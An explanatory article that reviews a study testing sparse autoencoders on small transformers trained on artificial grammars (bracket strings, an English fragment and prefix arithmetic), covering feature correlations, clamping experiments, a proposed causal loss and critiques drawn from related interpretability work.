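# Testing sparse autoencoders on formal languages: the study by Menon, Shrivastava, Krueger and Lubana

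## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why test one on an artificial language?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a list of numbers from inside the model, rewrites it as a combination of a few directions from a larger learned set, and rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as a topic or a part of speech, since the raw numbers do not. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

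In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Abhinav Menon, Manish Shrivastava, David Krueger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana tested SAEs on small models that had learned artificial grammars. They found units in the SAEs that track grammatical variables closely, but altering the ones they tested did not change the model's output. Menon and Shrivastava were at IIIT Hyderabad, Krueger at Mila in Montreal and Lubana at Harvard. Lubana conceived the project, and Menon led the analysis of the features the SAEs had extracted. The paper first appeared in October 2024 and won the best-paper award at a workshop on Foundation Model Interventions at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. It was published in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

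### Activations, and neurons that mix things

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Inside a block, an attention module carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the running total as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every later component reads from and writes to. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations, and they must contain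 whatever information the model has computed about the text so far.

A single neuron, meaning one unit of the MLP, can respond to several unrelated things, so the obvious method of reading activations one neuron at a time often works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

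The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. For example, a model whose activations consist of only two numbers could represent three concepts as three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the direction of the activation shows which one it is. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only when concepts are rare, and it makes each of the two numbers take part in representing several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks, along with the neurons that respond to several concepts as a result.

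We don't yet know whether superposition explains the mixed neurons in real models. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example in which a neuron becomes mixed without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

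More recently, several researchers have argued that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs do. These results weaken the general case for SAEs, but they bear less on the vectors that Menon and colleagues decompose, which come from the residual stream. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual axes, so there is little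 reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the version in the study computes

SAE(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds a vector of constants b_enc, and applies σ, which here is the ReLU function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is a list of latents, one number for each unit of the SAE's hidden layer. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction per latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds the constants b_dec. The SAE thus describes an activation by how much of each direction it contains, and for most directions that amount is zero.

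Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the original vector x and the rebuilt vector SAE(x). Reducing this error doesn't by itself require the SAE to use only a few latents for each input. With at least as many latents as dimensions, an SAE can copy its input almost perfectly while using most of its latents every time, and the directions need not mean anything. The study therefore also imposes sparsity, in one of two alternative ways.

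One is the L1 penalty. If z is the list of latents, training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. A penalty on the number of active latents would be closer to the aim, but that number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent, the step-by-step method of training, gets no signal from it. The substitute has side effects, which Barez and colleagues describe. It pushes down the value of a latent even when its concept is plainly present. It also leaves a loophole: an SAE can shrink all its latents and lengthen the decoder's directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. The usual remedy is to hold the directions to length one. Menon and colleagues normalise the decoder in only one of the four normalisation schemes they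 try, so on their description the loophole stays open in the other three.

The alternative, top-k, keeps the k largest latents after the encoder has run and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty on the size of the latents. However, the experimenter has to choose k, and the same limit applies to every token, however simple or complicated its context.

### A concept in the activations and a concept in use

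In both versions of the training, the error only compares x with its copy and doesn't depend on what the later blocks do with x. Bricken and colleagues note that because the training of their own SAEs doesn't use a latent's effect on the output, that effect can serve as an independent check on what the latent means.

The check can fail because an activation may contain information that no later part of the model uses, and an SAE still lowers its error by reproducing that information. A latent might fire on every adjective because the activation happens to encode which word it is, while the model computes its next prediction from something else. So when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they set out to establish two things about a latent. The concept should reliably be present in the text when the latent is active,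 which they call specificity, and changing the latent's value should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept.

Menon and colleagues call any latent a "feature" if its activity correlates with something a person can name. In their survey, Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that are also causally relevant, so a feature by the first definition may not meet the second.

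Steering, which means changing a latent to change what the model writes, works only if the latent has a causal effect on the output. The need for causal evidence is less obvious in monitoring, where someone watches a latent for a warning sign, because a correlation is enough to raise an alarm as long as it holds. But a monitor has to work on inputs that nobody tested. If the latent merely accompanies the computation of interest, the correlation can fail under new conditions, and the computation can then happen without the latent activating. Evidence that the model uses the latent doesn't rule this out, since there may be a second route to the same behaviour, but it removes one way the monitor can fail.

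### The precedent from computer vision

Computer vision researchers had faced a related problem years earlier, when they trained autoencoders to try to recover the separate factors behind images, such as an object's shape, its position and the lighting. They call this goal disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the images alone are not enough to identify those factors.

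Their theorem shows that, for two or more statistically independent factors z, infinitely many one-to-one functions f mix the factors completely without changing their distribution. Mixing is complete when, almost everywhere, a change in any one entry of z changes every entry of f(z). The easiest case is a round cloud of points whose two coordinates are independent normal variables. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new coordinate is a blend of both old ones. The theorem also covers distributions that rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

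Suppose that z generates the images. A second process that starts from f(z) can generate the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of images can distinguish the two. A representation that separates the factors of one process must entangle those of the other. Choosing between them requires supervision or inductive biases, which are preferences built into a network's design and training.

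Locatello and colleagues add that the task may still be feasible in practice, because real data have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, they found no way to pick out the good ones without access to the true factors. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in the scores. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues consider that a small share and say that settings and random seeds matter more. Menon and colleagues cite the same figure to show how much the objective matters, and the figure is consistent with both interpretations.

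The theorem does not prove that SAEs must fail, because it covers arbitrary ways of generating data from independent factors, whereas an SAE assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. That assumption is an inductive bias. Older results show that recovery is possible when the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and not normally distributed. The theorem is still a warning that an SAE's findings depend on the assumptions built into it, and later work has examined which concepts each SAE design can find. The theorem also does not address causal use, and a model might make no use of a true factor even if an SAE recovers it perfectly.

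### Three languages with known variables

The vision experiments were possible because the images were synthetic. Someone who generates a picture of a red square in the upper left corner knows which factors went into it. Nobody has a list of the factors behind ordinary text, so Menon and colleagues generated their own text using probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules with probabilities attached. A generator begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing symbols according to the rules until only words remain.

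Their simplest language, Dyck-2, contains all correctly matched strings of round and square brackets, such as ( [ ] ) but not ( [ ) ]. The natural variable is depth, the number of brackets still open.

The English fragment has six parts of speech (nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions) with ten words each. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The rules allow an adjective before a noun, an adverb after a verb phrase, and conjunctions between phrases of the same kind. There are no relative clauses or subject-verb agreement. The candidate variables here are the parts of speech.

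Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments. Each digit from 0 to 9 is a complete expression. Three operators take one expression as an argument, three take two, and three take three. The number of arguments a symbol takes is its arity, which is zero for a digit. A reader can check a string by tracking only how many expressions are still missing. This count starts at 1, because the whole string has to form one expression, and each symbol changes it by its arity minus 1. For the string "un2 tern1 dig8 bin0 tern2 bin2 bin2 dig6 dig7 dig5", which Menon and colleagues use as a prompt, the count changes as follows.

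| Symbol | Arity | Change | Expressions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1 |
| un2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tern1 | 3 | +2 | 3 |
| dig8 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| bin0 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| tern2 | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| bin2 | 2 | +1 | 6 |
| bin2 | 2 | +1 | 7 |
| dig6 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| dig7 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| dig5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The number at the end of an operator's name is only a label. The string is missing four expressions at the end: two arguments of tern2, one of bin0 and one of tern1. Four more digits would complete it.

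Under these rules, as long as at least one expression is missing, the next symbol comes from the same distribution whether the count of missing expressions is 1 or 8. When the count reaches zero, the string must end. A model that writes valid expressions has to detect that point, and keeping a count is the natural way to do it.

Menon and colleagues describe depth, the counter and the parts of speech as necessary and sufficient for generating the data, but this is too strong for two of the languages. Depth alone does not determine whether the next closing bracket should be round or square. In the English fragment, as they point out, what may follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. They also acknowledge that each language may have several equivalent descriptions. The grammar therefore provides candidates for what a model represents, which is much more than anyone has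 for ordinary text, but a trained model may represent a different set of variables that works equally well.

For each language they trained a transformer with two blocks, four attention heads and 128-dimensional activations. More than 99% of the strings these models generate are valid, so each model must carry some equivalent of the variables it needs. The SAEs work on the output of the first block, so the second block can respond to any change an experimenter makes there. They have 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 128 to 1,024. Templeton and colleagues used between one million and 34 million. Training many variants at this small scale takes little compute, but the scale also removes some of the difficulty that SAEs are meant to overcome. The 128 dimensions leave ample room for sixty words and six parts of speech, so these models are under little pressure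 to represent concepts in overlapping directions.

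## Do the features that SAEs find control what the model writes?

Menon and colleagues inspected the latents in these SAEs by hand to find out what they respond to. They compared strings that activate a latent with strings that don't, guessed what the latent tracks, and computed the Pearson correlation between its activity and the values it would have if the guess were right. A correlation of 1 means that the latent follows the explanation perfectly, up to scale. Others have used language models to write such explanations, but Menon and colleagues wrote their own because a language model might not have learned these grammars. They looked only at SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of generated strings that are valid when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions in place of its own activations.

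They list ten features. The last column below shows whether they report clamping the latent, which means fixing it at a chosen value while the model runs to see whether the output changes.

| What the latent tracks | Language | SAE | Correlation | Clamping result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more expression needed | Expr | 256 latents, k = 16 | 0.972 | Yes |
| Last token of the string | Expr | 1,024 latents, L1 weight 0.001 | 0.984 | No |
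| Verbs | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.964 | Yes |
| Adjectives | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.985 | Yes |
| Adverbs | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.999 | Yes |
| Conjunctions | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.932 | Yes |
| No open bracket of one type | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.925 | No |
| No open bracket of the other type | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.814 | No |
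| Depth of 11 or more | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.924 | No |
| All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.912 | No |

These correlations are high, and the SAEs had no labels to learn from. The Dyck-2 depth latent fires where at least 11 brackets are open, so it marks a threshold rather than counting depth. The mean depth in the data is 8.3. Other Dyck-2 latents take related values at an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. Menon and colleagues also write that top-k SAEs contain a feature for every part of speech, though their list has none for nouns or pronouns.

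Menon et al. take the "one more expression" latent as strong evidence that the Expr model keeps a count, because finding the same positions without a counter requires a much more complicated procedure. That inference is reasonable, but a model can keep a count without using this latent's direction to decide what to write.

### How much depends on the training settings

Whether an SAE preserves the model's behaviour at all depends heavily on how it is trained. Menon and colleagues measured reconstruction accuracy under four normalisation schemes. One of them uses a "pre-bias", a learned vector added before encoding and subtracted after decoding. Each percentage below is an average over all the SAE sizes and sparsity settings they tried.

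| Language | Sparsity method | No normalisation | Input and decoder, with pre-bias | Input only | Input and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Top-k | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Expr | Top-k | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| Expr | L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| English | Top-k | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |
| English | L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

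Menon and colleagues see no clear trend here, but normalising both the input and the reconstruction fails everywhere, and top-k beats L1 in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the remaining one, a case in Expr, both methods fail.

The averages are weak evidence of what a well-tuned L1 SAE could do, because the 33.31% for Expr could come from a few good SAEs and many useless ones. The "last token" latent belongs to an L1 SAE, so at least one of them passed the filter for high reconstruction accuracy. That latent also seems to conflict with the statement in the paper's introduction that L1 models "consistently fail to find interpretable features".

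Each SAE was also trained only briefly, for 5,000 steps, compared with 70,000 for the transformers. Menon and colleagues take the top-k method from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). In that paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues say one advantage of top-k is that it removes the need to tune the weight of an L1 penalty. They also measured a separate problem, which is that L1 pushes the values of the latents down. When they kept the same latents active in a trained L1 SAE and re-optimised only their values, the values rose on average and the reconstruction improved, but this closed only part of the gap to top-k.

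A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much tuning matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained L1 and top-k SAEs on a synthetic model that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Raising the L1 weight from 0.003 to 0.1 increased recovery from 15% to 77%, while the best top-k setting reached 100%. At about four active latents, reconstruction error was 0.014 for the L1 SAE and 0.011 for the top-k SAE. The comparison with the formal languages is loose, because reconstruction error doesn't measure whether generated strings are valid. Still, L1 worked fairly well here, which suggests that part of its failure in the formal languages comes from the choice of penalty weights and the short training.

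### The clamping test

High correlations don't show what happens when someone changes a latent. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Let F be the function from a model's activations to its output, and let ζ be a direction along which the observed activations never differ. Then F(x) and F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁), where x₁ is one of the observed activations, are equal on all the data, so every correlation is the same for both. But the two functions respond differently to an edit that moves the activation along ζ, and the difference can be of any size. In a 128-dimensional model with thousands of strings, the activations probably vary in every direction, so this exact construction may not apply. The reasoning still applies, because clamping a latent on every token creates activations that never occur in the data.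 Finding out what an edit does therefore requires looking inside the model or making the edit.

Menon and colleagues made the change. Write B₁ and B₂ for the transformer's two blocks, E and D for the SAE's encoder and decoder, and U for the final conversion into scores for the next token. They split the run into two functions:

f(t) = E(B₁(t)) and g(z) = U B₂(D(z))

The function f runs the first block on the token vectors t and encodes the result as latents z. The experimenter then fixes one latent at a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. The function g decodes the altered latents, runs the second block on the reconstruction and produces the scores.

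Menon and colleagues based the values on v_max, the largest absolute value that the latent reaches over 1,280 sequences. For the parts of speech, they used eleven evenly spaced values from −v_max to v_max and repeated the intervention at every token while the model generated text. Setting a latent to zero removes its contribution. A latent that has passed through ReLU is never negative, but they included negative values in case a latent's direction represented the opposite of the explanation.

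A strength of this design is that the second block receives only the decoded vector, so information that the SAE failed to reconstruct cannot reach the output by another path. Anything that compensates for a clamped latent must therefore be in the other latents.

For Expr, Menon et al. gave the model four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and clamped the "one more expression" latent at −v_max, 0 and v_max. They expected a high value to make the model stop after one more expression and a low value to make it write either more than one or none, or the reverse if the latent's direction was opposite. At every clamp value, the model wrote exactly the number of expressions each string needed.

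For English, Menon and colleagues held the adjective latent at each of the eleven values while the model wrote sentences from scratch. Neither the share of each part of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. They found the same for other parts of speech, which an earlier version of their paper identifies as verbs, conjunctions and adverbs. They report no clamping results for ordinary SAEs on Dyck-2.

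### Could the Expr latent have had an effect?

The rules of Expr treat all counts above zero alike, so a model can write perfect expressions without distinguishing a count of 1 from a count of 4, as long as it detects when the count reaches zero. This makes the Expr result less surprising than it looks, though Menon and colleagues don't discuss this explanation.

The model may use a count of 1 at one token to recognise a count of zero at the next, so the test could find an effect. But the first block can also compute the zero from scratch, since its attention module has access to all the earlier symbols. In that case, forcing the "one more expression" latent up or down should have no effect, even though the model depends on a counter.

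The "last token" latent would be a better target. In a complete expression, the count reaches zero exactly at the last token. If the model uses this latent, raising it should make the model stop too early, and removing it should make the model continue past the end of the expression.

A test of the Dyck-2 depth latent would have a similar problem. The grammar gives no reason for a string at depth 11 to continue differently from one at depth 3 if the contents of their innermost open brackets are the same. The latents for "no open bracket" of a given type are more promising to test, because a closing bracket of that type would then be illegal. Raising one of these latents should make the model write fewer closing brackets of that type.

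The adjective latent doesn't have this problem. In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, so the model must distinguish adjectives from other words. If it does so through this latent, clamping it should change the model's output.

### Backup copies

The English model may still encode that a word is an adjective after someone removes the adjective latent. Other latents might fire on particular adjectives, or on groups of them, and give the second block all the information it needs. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability experiments systematically miss causes when several components are each sufficient for the same effect. Removing any one of them leaves the effect in place, so someone who tests them one at a time may conclude that none of them matters.

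This objection is stronger against the zero setting than against the high ones. When the latent is set to v_max on every token, each noun and verb also carries a strong adjective signal. If the second block relied on that signal, it would receive contradictory information about most words in the sentence, and the share of nouns in the output should change. The share didn't change, which suggests that the second block barely responds to this direction, at least over the range tested.

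The experiments could have missed an effect for two reasons. First, the change to the activation may have been small. A latent contributes its value times its decoder direction, and because the listed SAEs don't normalise those directions, we can't tell from v_max alone how large the change is compared with the whole activation. Menon and colleagues don't give that figure. Second, the measurements are coarse. A modest change in the next-token probabilities might not be visible in a plot of how many nouns and verbs the model wrote, or in a count of expressions. Comparing the probabilities directly would be more sensitive, as would using the model's gradients. On four pairs of language models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output, and were right in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect.

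### Too many active latents

The English SAEs in the list have 1,024 latents and allow 128 of them to be active at once. The activations also have 128 dimensions, so this limit does little to stop an SAE from copying its input.

According to Gao and colleagues, reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activation. The SAE can then do well by learning the k directions that explain the most variance, with many of them active almost all the time. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, they saw this clearly at k = 512, two-thirds of the dimension, and removing single latents had less interpretable effects there than at smaller values of k. In the English SAEs, k equals the full dimension.

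Bal's synthetic model, where the features are known, shows the same danger. The top-k SAE recovered every well-represented feature with four active latents in eight dimensions, but only 23% of them with nine, even though its reconstruction error was about 18 times lower with nine. Menon and colleagues only analysed SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy. That is sensible, since we can't learn anything from clamping if the model has already stopped working, but it may also favour SAEs that are too dense.

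Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effects of allowing too few or too many active latents. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an average of 5, 11 or 18 active latents. At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, and this mixture had a lower error than the true features would have had under the same limit (2.73 against 4.88). Training therefore favors incorrect latents when the limit is too low. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

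We don't know the right number of active latents for the English model. A language with sixty words and six parts of speech probably needs far fewer than 128 at a time, so these SAEs probably use too many. Given Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence, the adjective latent could still be one of the correct ones. Its correlation of 0.985 doesn't confirm this, because it only measures when the latent fires, which the encoder determines. The effect of clamping depends on the decoder direction, which could be wrong even if the latent fires on exactly the right words.

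Bal found cases of the reverse. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 latents whose decoder directions matched a known feature never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the same was true of 17 of 22. Some of these latents could still steer the model through their decoder directions, but removing them had no effect. A latent can therefore fire at the wrong times even if its direction has the right effect, and vice versa.

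The Expr SAE in the list allows only 16 active latents, so the objection about density doesn't apply to it. If Menon and colleagues clamped latents from the SAEs they list, the null result for English may be due to SAEs that are too dense, and the one for Expr may be due to a latent that tracks something the model never needed to use.

### What to compare the latents with

Neither result is compared with a direction found by another method, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the activations. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained probes to predict stack depth from a transformer's hidden states, extracted the main direction from the probe and removed it while the model ran. Prediction accuracy collapsed almost completely. At least in those models, a simple supervised method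 found a direction for depth that affected predictions.

The same test on the Expr model would help to explain the null result. If changing a probe's direction for the count altered where the model stopped, but changing the latent did not, the SAE would have found a feature that correlates with the count and missed the direction the model uses. If neither had an effect, the intervention might be at fault, or the model might keep several copies of the count. The case for the test is somewhat better in English, because SAEs that Menon and colleagues later trained with an extra causal term had visible effects when clamped.

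For Dyck-2, such a comparison should include more than depth. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses both probing and intervention to study depth and the stack top in two-layer transformers trained on bracket strings. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines the type of the next closing bracket.

### How general is the claim?

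Menon and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. They write in the abstract that latents that correlate with features of the input "do not always" have a causal impact, in the introduction that such latents "rarely" do, and in the appendix that "the bulk of features have no causal effects on the model computation". They are most cautious in the workshop version, where they claim that the presence of such latents does not imply a causal function.

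The cautious versions of the claim need only one convincing counterexample, and the adjective latent is a fairly good one, despite the doubts about density and the size of the intervention. The claim about most features needs much more evidence. The clamping results cover five latents, all chosen because a person could name what they track, and the SAEs they come from have hundreds of others. Supporting the broader claim would require clamping every latent, or at least a random sample, and measuring the change in next-token probabilities, which would take very little compute with models this small.

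## Can an SAE be trained to find features that the model uses?

The reconstruction error doesn't measure what the model does with an activation, so Menon and colleagues added a third term to the training loss, alongside the error and the sparsity penalty. In the English model, some of the resulting latents did change the model's output, which they present as a proof of concept. The term is odd, though, because it doesn't directly reward a latent for having an effect.

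### Related samples as supervision

The idea comes from computer vision. If images alone can't identify the factors behind them, a second, related image can help and is easy to get. Menon and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 that use such pairs: *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, by Locatello, Poole and colleagues, and *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, by Klindt, Schott and colleagues. For example, a ball may move between two consecutive video frames while its colour and the lighting stay the same, so the difference between the frames isolates its position. This is called weak supervision because the extra information comes from other samples and nobody has to label the true factors.

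Menon and colleagues treat the tokens of one sequence as the related samples. The analogy is fairly loose, because neighbouring frames share almost everything, whereas an adjective and the verb two words later have little in common in a language this simple. Their training term also doesn't measure which latents two tokens share, and uses the second token only to determine how to alter the first.

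### The causal loss

For each token, Menon and colleagues find the token in the same sequence whose latents are nearest, measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. Call the two lists of latents z₁ and z₂. They draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and mix the lists in that proportion. As in the clamping test, g stands for the rest of the run, from the decoder through the second block to the scores for the next token. The causal loss is

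‖g(λz₁ + (1−λ)z₂) − [λg(z₁) + (1−λ)g(z₂)]‖²

averaged over the scores. It compares the output of the blended latents with the blend of the two outputs. They choose the nearest token to keep the change small, so that the SAE learns from slight edits and the original latents are not simply overwritten.

Suppose there is only one latent and one output score, with z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 and λ = 0.5. The blended latent is then 1. The cost depends on the shape of g:

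| g(z) | Output of the blend, g(1) | Blend of the outputs g(0) and g(2) | Causal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z − 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| z/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, whatever z is | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The term rewards linearity, so it penalises the first function, which has a threshold, but not the second, which is linear. It also doesn't penalise the constant function, which describes a latent that the second block ignores completely. Such latents are the problem Menon and colleagues set out to solve. They had considered maximising the change that an edit causes, which is more direct, but rejected it because it would reward arbitrary changes as much as meaningful ones.

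One reason a reward for linearity might help is that the loss still includes the reconstruction error. If the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, two tokens with different predictions must have different outputs g(z₁) and g(z₂). If g is also linear between them, the difference in output is a sum of separate contributions from the latents that differ, so at least one of those contributions must be nonzero.

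Training for linearity also discourages redundancy, where removing one latent makes no difference because another can replace it. Suppose latents a and b are each sufficient for the same effect, so the output is the smaller of 1 and a + b. Halfway between "both off" and "both on", each latent is at 0.5 and the output is already 1, while the average of the two outputs is 0.5. The loss is therefore 0.25. Menon and colleagues don't give or test this argument, but it would explain how a term that doesn't penalize dead latents could still produce live ones.

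The term has a limited effect because it only covers the space between nearest neighbours. The nearest token to an adjective may well be another adjective, with the same predictions for the next word. The term then only requires the mixture to give those predictions too, and doesn't constrain the path from an adjective to a verb.

### What changed in the English model

The SAEs trained with the causal loss had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In the grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, so raising an adjective latent should produce more nouns. Anything except another verb can follow a verb, so raising a verb latent should make verbs rarer. Only conjunctions and other adverbs can follow an adverb, so raising an adverb latent should produce more of those. Menon and colleagues clamped the latents over the same range as before and saw all three effects.

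This is better evidence than an unspecific change would have been, since almost any large enough disturbance will change a model's output. However, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech moved noticeably away from normal.

Menon and colleagues connect this to work by Träuble and colleagues (2021) on correlated factors. If two factors usually occur together in the data, a representation that fully separates them fits the data less well than one that mixes them, so training tends to mix them. Changing one factor then disturbs the other. On this account, the factors in the English model would be the mix of parts of speech and grammaticality.

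A simpler explanation is that the experimenters damage the sentences by clamping the latent at every token. If an adjective latent works perfectly and is high at every token, the model will write a noun after every word, including after other nouns, and the grammar never allows two nouns in a row. So even a perfectly separated adjective latent would make the sentences ungrammatical. Clamping the latent at a single position would distinguish the two explanations. If the next word becomes a noun and the rest of the sentence adapts to it, the latent is fine and clamping it at every token caused the damage.

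The comparison with ordinary SAEs is also imperfect, because Menon and colleagues clamped groups of latents only in the causally trained SAEs. In the main experiment they clamped one adjective latent, as before. But the causally trained SAEs have several latents for each part of speech, and the appendix reports the effect of clamping random groups of them together. An earlier version of the paper gives the group sizes: 15, 8, 4 or 2 of the 15 adjective latents; 5, 4, 3 or 2 of the 5 verb latents; and 13, 7, 4 or 2 of the 13 adverb latents. Fifteen latents at their maximum can move an activation much further than one can, and a group test might have revealed an effect in the ordinary SAEs too, particularly if backup copies were hiding it.

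Even the comparison of single latents needs to control for the size of the intervention, because the causal loss may have lengthened the decoder directions, and the same clamping rule would then produce a bigger push. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 sparse dictionaries for a model of astronomical images, with every intervention scaled to the same size. All 15 steered the model better than random directions did, but with large interventions even the random directions reached 48% on the steering measure, up from 13.4%. The dictionaries also varied between random seeds by more than the effect being tested, and reconstruction quality didn't identify the good ones. Menon and colleagues report neither random directions nor repeated seeds for their causally trained SAEs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to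 the new loss term.

### Does the causal loss favour the MLP?

Several features disappeared under the new training. Menon and colleagues found no conjunction latent, and they found no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 and Expr, although ordinary SAEs had produced bracket and counter latents.

They explain this by the preference for linearity. In the second block, the MLP is closer to linear than attention is. It has two linear maps with one simple nonlinear function between them, and that function is close to linear for large positive inputs. Attention is more complicated because the activations determine both what information it carries and how much weight each earlier token gets. An SAE can therefore lower its causal loss by writing in directions that affect the MLP and avoiding those that affect attention.

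This fits the list of surviving features well. The same kinds of word can follow an adjective, verb or adverb wherever it appears, so the model can predict them from the current word alone. What can follow a noun depends on its role in the sentence, and what can follow a conjunction depends on whether it joins noun phrases or verb phrases. Those predictions need information from earlier in the sentence, which only attention can supply. Bracket depth and the Expr counter also depend on earlier tokens.

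It is still an explanation after the fact, and failed training is an alternative for Dyck-2 and Expr. So Menon and colleagues tested it directly. Ignoring normalisation, the second block computes

B₂(x) = x + attn(x) + MLP(x + attn(x))

where x is the decoded activation. They clamped an adjective latent at its maximum, which changes x, and then added the resulting changes to the clean output one at a time. For each they measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, from the normal run and from the fully clamped run.

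| Change added to the normal output | Divergence from normal run | Divergence from clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x itself | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Change in attention's output | 0.000091 | 1.38 |
| Change in the MLP's output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| Change in the MLP's output if only its input from attention changes | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Change in the MLP's output if only its input from x changes | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

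The first three rows fit the explanation. The change in the MLP's output reproduces nearly the whole effect of the clamp, and the other two changes do almost nothing. But the MLP also receives the output of attention, so these rows don't show how the adjective signal reached the MLP. It could have come straight from x, as Menon and colleagues believe, or through attention.

The last two rows are meant to test this, but as labelled they contradict the text. Changing only the MLP's input from attention almost reproduces the clamped run, with a divergence of 0.04, while changing only its input from x leaves the output nearly normal. Menon and colleagues predict the opposite in their equations, then write that the results are as expected. The labels may have been swapped. The earlier version of the paper has the same labels and numbers, so it doesn't settle whether they were.

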